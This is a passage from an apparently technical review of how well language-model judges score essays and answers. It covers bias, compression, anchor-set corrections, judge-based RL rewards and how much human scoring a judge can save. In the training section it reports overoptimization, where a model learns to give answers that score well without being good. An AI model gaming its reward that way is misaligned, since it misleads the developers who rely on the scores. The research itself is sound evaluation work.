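An evaluator who uses a pass mark needs accurate scores near that mark. Suppose people score 100 answers from 1 to 5, and the pass mark is 4. A judge with no average bias but strong compression (b = 0.4) scores the same answers and rounds to whole numbers.

| Human score | Number of answers | Judge's score before rounding | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.4 | 3 |
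| 3 | 40 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.2 | 2 |

People pass 30 answers and the judge passes only 10 of them, so two-thirds of the good answers fail. The mean signed error is zero, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Lowering the pass mark to 3 doesn't help, because the judge then passes 90 answers, 60 of them wrongly. The compression can be corrected if the evaluator has the scores from before rounding, because a pass mark of 3.4 then selects exactly the right 30. Rounding permanently removes the information needed for this correction.

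The same judge is too generous at a low pass mark. With a pass mark of 2, it passes every answer, including the ten that people scored 1. This matters for safety tests, which are often meant to catch the worst outputs.

Real judges are usually severe and noisy as well. When Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 to the Brazilian essays, Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%.

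On one set of American essays, with a pass mark of 4 out of 6 and one human rater's scores taken as correct, the median judge wrongly failed 66% of all essays. The other human rater wrongly failed 4%.

### Training

Developers also use judges' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B both to answer questions and to write a rubric for each question. A separate, fixed judge scored the answers using those rubrics. The researchers rewarded answers that scored high, and rubrics that led the judge to score better answers above worse ones. They assumed that answers from later in training were better than earlier ones.

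They repeated the training with Qwen3 judges of six sizes. The table shows each judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the trained model's average result on twelve other benchmarks.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 22.1% | 46.0% | 61.6% | 59.5% | 67.6% | 66.5% |
| Trained model's average | 67.9% | 69.3% | 66.5% | 67.1% | 69.0% | 67.7% |

The 1.7B judge produced the best model, although the four larger judges were 14 to 22 points more accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that larger judges may tolerate vague criteria, which would put less pressure on the model to write precise rubrics, but they did not test this.

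The differences could also be due to chance. The trained models' averages all lie within 2.8 points of one another, there is only one result per judge, and the 14B judge's result was close to the 1.7B judge's. Two programming benchmarks account for about 70% of the gap between the 1.7B and 4B judges' results. The experiment is good evidence that a small judge can be enough for training, but weak evidence that it is better than a larger one.

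The level and spread of a judge's scores may also matter less here than in other uses. The training method compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question, so a constant shift cancels out. The usual version also divides by the standard deviation of those scores, which cancels uniform compression. Ties remain a problem, because when all the answers to a question get the same score, there is no signal about which are better.

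A reward model's high accuracy did not guarantee good training results either. A Skywork reward model reached 86.4% on RewardBench 2, but the model trained on its scores averaged only 59.7%. Li and colleagues consider this consistent with overoptimization, in which a model learns to give answers that score well without being good.

### Trends over time

Changing the judge can create a false trend in scores. Sunkavalli calculated that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 would lower a group's essay scores by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, even if the quality of the essays stayed the same. A school could easily mistake this drop for a real fall in standards.

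Correcting each version separately with 100 human-scored essays reduced the false change to 0.1 points on average, though any single correction would be off by no more than 13 points 95% of the time.

Detecting a change takes less work and no human scores. The evaluator keeps a fixed set of essays, has the new version score them, and compares each new score with the old one. For four of the five version changes in the study, 20 essays gave this test at least an 86% chance of detecting the change. The smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. A monitor based on QWK detected the largest change 77% of the time with 20 essays, but it doesn't show whether the new judge is harsher or more lenient.

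### Correcting scores with an anchor set

A correction takes five steps:

1. Choose a sample of the outputs and have people score it, ideally with two independent raters for each output.
2. Have the judge score the same outputs with the prompt, scale and model version that it will use for the rest.
3. Plot the judge's error (judge score minus human score) against the human score.
4. Use the plot to choose a shift, a stretch or a set of cut-points.
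5. Test the correction on human-scored outputs that played no part in choosing it.

On the plot, a flat band of points below zero means severity, and a downward slope suggests compression. Regression to the mean steepens the slope unless the evaluator calculates the error using a second rater's scores. Wide scatter around the line means noise or disagreement about particular outputs, which shifting or rescaling the scores can't remove.

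A random sample may contain too few excellent outputs. Only 72 of the 1,000 American essays in the study by Rangel and Davalos had human scores of 5 or 6, so a random anchor set of 100 would contain about seven such essays.

A shift and a stretch fit into one formula:

corrected score = human average + f × (judge score − judge average)

Both averages come from the anchor set. With f = 1, the formula only shifts the scores. A larger f also stretches them, but it multiplies the noise by the same factor. Suppose the human scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge has b = 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.4.

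| Correction | f | Average for outputs people scored 5 | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Smallest squared error | 1.22 | 4.22 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Match the human spread | 1.56 | 4.56 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Undo the compression (1/b) | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Stretching the scores to undo the compression gives the best outputs the right score on average, but it makes the typical error larger. The correlation with human scores stays at 0.78 in every row because stretching adds no information. Stretching helps more when the judge is less noisy. If the noise were only 0.2, multiplying by 2 would reduce the mean squared error from 0.29 to 0.16. Stretching therefore helps least when a small judge is both compressed and noisy, even though such a judge seems to need the most correction.

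Cut-points are more flexible. They divide the judge's scores into bands and assign a corrected score to each, so they can correct for a judge that compresses the top of the scale more than the bottom. But they need more anchors, because each boundary depends on only a few outputs.

### How many anchors?

A large bias shows up in a small sample. Kucia and colleagues, in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, looked for the smallest sample in which the 95% interval for the mean signed error excluded zero. They tested 200 combinations of model, trait, prompt and part of a dataset. The median was 10 essays on ASAP 2.0 and 5 on each of the other two datasets. But a tenth of the combinations on ASAP 2.0 and DREsS needed about 176 essays or more, and the maximum was 1,460.

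The required number is roughly

n = (1.96 × standard deviation of the errors / mean error)²

For Llama 3.1 70B with the full rubric on ASAP 2.0, the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.85. It would take about 11 essays to detect a mean error of half a point, and about 1,100 to detect the model's actual error of 0.05. Kucia and colleagues needed 515 essays in one part of the dataset and 1,460 in the other.

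Detecting a bias is easier than measuring it. With 10 essays and the same standard deviation, the estimated shift would have a standard error of 0.27 points. The smallest samples in the study are probably too small, because intervals from five essays tend to be too narrow and the search stopped at the first sample that passed.

Sunkavalli tested corrections on essays outside the anchor set. Without correction, the judges' typical error (the root mean squared error) on the Brazilian essays was 191 points out of 1,000. A simple shift reduced it to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Also matching the spread of the human scores reduced it to 154, though this improvement over the shift could be due to chance. A more flexible method, which matches each percentile of the judge's scores to the same percentile of the human scores, did worse, at 178, probably because it fitted chance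 features of the 100 anchors.

The shift reduced Nova Lite's wrongly failed essays from 56% of all essays to 10%, but raised its wrongly passed essays from 1% to 16%. Its total error rate fell from 57% to 26%. Sunkavalli concludes that even after correction, none of the judges should make pass/fail decisions unassisted.

A correction also may not carry over to another task. When Sunkavalli replaced the five separate ENEM scores with one overall score, the judges' severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations for the same essays. An evaluator who changes the rubric therefore needs new anchors, or at least new human scores for the old ones.

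Estimating the correction first and then treating it as exact ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. *Skewed Score*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a statistical model that estimates the judge's bias and the differences between systems together, so uncertainty about the bias widens the intervals around the results.

### Calibration with cut-points and essay length

Rangel and Davalos fit cut-points on anchor essays and tested them on the remaining essays. The table shows the results with 100 anchors, averaged over 40 random splits of the essays.

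| Method | QWK | Essays people scored 5 or 6 that got a 5 or 6 | Essays people scored 1 that got a 1 | Essays off by two or more points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncorrected | 0.575 | 9% | 21% | 6.6% |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.538 | 53% | 54% | 19.6% |
| Average of three models with cut-points | 0.621 | 49% | 52% | 10.2% |
| Essay length alone | 0.688 | 58% | 35% | 6.1% |
| Three models plus essay length | 0.758 | 71% | 45% | 3.2% |

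For a single model, the cut-points restored the high and low scores but tripled the number of large errors, and QWK fell. The model gave whole-number scores, almost all of them 2, 3 or 4, so the cut-points could only relabel whole groups of essays. Changing every 4 to a 5 corrects the scores of excellent essays but inflates those of merely good ones. Even with 400 anchors, QWK reached only 0.601.

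Averaging three models gives scores in steps of a third of a point, which leaves more places for the boundaries. The largest improvement came from adding essay length. In one division of the essays, the formula was

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × average model score + 1.39 × log of the word count

with boundaries at 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. An essay of 610 words that got a 3 from all three models had s = 3.68, which is above three of the boundaries, so its corrected score was 4. (The human score was 5.) An essay of 345 words with the same three scores would have s of about 2.9 and keep its 3.

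This method reached a QWK of 0.716 with 25 anchors and 0.771 with 400, compared with 0.745 between human raters. Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration, not model capacity, limits the scores. Their results only partly support this, because calibration without essay length reached 0.621. Most of the remaining gain came from new information about how people had scored the essays.

That information may not reflect quality. If human raters reward length for its own sake, the formula copies their bias, and students could raise their scores by padding. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length for consequential decisions and recommend it mainly as a baseline.

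The method carried over fairly well to new assignments. When fitted on six assignments and tested on the remaining one, it averaged 0.74 and scored at least 0.70 on five of the seven. On the assignment with the longest essays, it scored 0.63, lower than the best uncorrected model's 0.70.

### Why averaging judges does not restore the spread

If three judges all halve the distance between strong and weak outputs, so does their average. Averaging also removes some noise, which makes the scores even less spread out. With b = 0.5 and independent noise of 0.4, the spread ratio falls from 0.64 for one judge to 0.55 for the average of three. But the order improves, and the correlation rises from 0.78 to 0.91. Averaging is therefore useful before a stretch but does not replace it.

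Averaging several judges removes little noise when their errors are correlated, as they usually are. At a correlation of 0.75, about the level among Corsi and colleagues' three models, averaging three judges reduces the noise only from 0.40 to 0.37. In Rangel and Davalos's study, the best single model had a QWK of 0.604, higher than the median score of the three best models (0.594) or of 17 models (0.535).

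Calling one judge repeatedly helps even less, because it removes only run-to-run variation. Sunkavalli found that most judges' scores were already consistent after one call, so more calls made a biased score more stable but no more accurate.

Li and colleagues also tried combining judges for training, using five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and five ways of combining their verdicts. With every method, the trained model did worse (66.2% to 67.7%) than the one trained with the single 1.7B judge (69.3%). Li and colleagues suspect that differences in how the judges used the scale diluted the signal. Differences in severity cancel when every judge scores both answers, so they can't be the reason on their own, but differences in spread could be, since a judge with widely spread but noisy scores dominates an average. Alternatively, the added judges may have been too weak, as three of the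 five models had only 1 billion parameters.

### How much human scoring a judge can save

An evaluator who wants only a system's average score can combine a few human scores with many judge scores:

estimate = human average on the anchors + λ × (judge average on all other outputs − judge average on the anchors)

Suppose people give the anchors an average score of 3.2, while the judge averages 2.7 on the anchors and 2.8 on the other outputs. With λ = 1, the estimated human average for the other outputs is 3.2 + (2.8 − 2.7) = 3.3. The judge's severity cancels because it affects both judge averages equally. The best λ also allows for compression and noise. With plenty of judge scores, it equals the factor with the smallest squared error in the table of corrections, which is 1.22 for that judge.

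Dorner and colleagues show that this method can make each human score worth at most

1 / (1 − r²)

human scores, where r is the correlation between judge and human scores for that system's outputs. For right-or-wrong scores, they prove that no other unbiased method does better without further information about the individual questions. More judge scores bring the evaluator closer to this limit but never past it.

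The limit is especially tight for the newest systems. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers are, r² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human scores needed. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, larger savings were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

Since r doesn't depend on level or compression, a larger judge saves human work only if it agrees better with people about the order of the outputs. Narayanan's Qwen2.5 judges had average correlations with expert ratings of 0.13 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.48 at 7 billion and 0.55 at 32 billion. If the correlations were the same within each system's summaries, adding the judges' scores would make 100 expert ratings worth at most about 102, 130 and 143 ratings, respectively.
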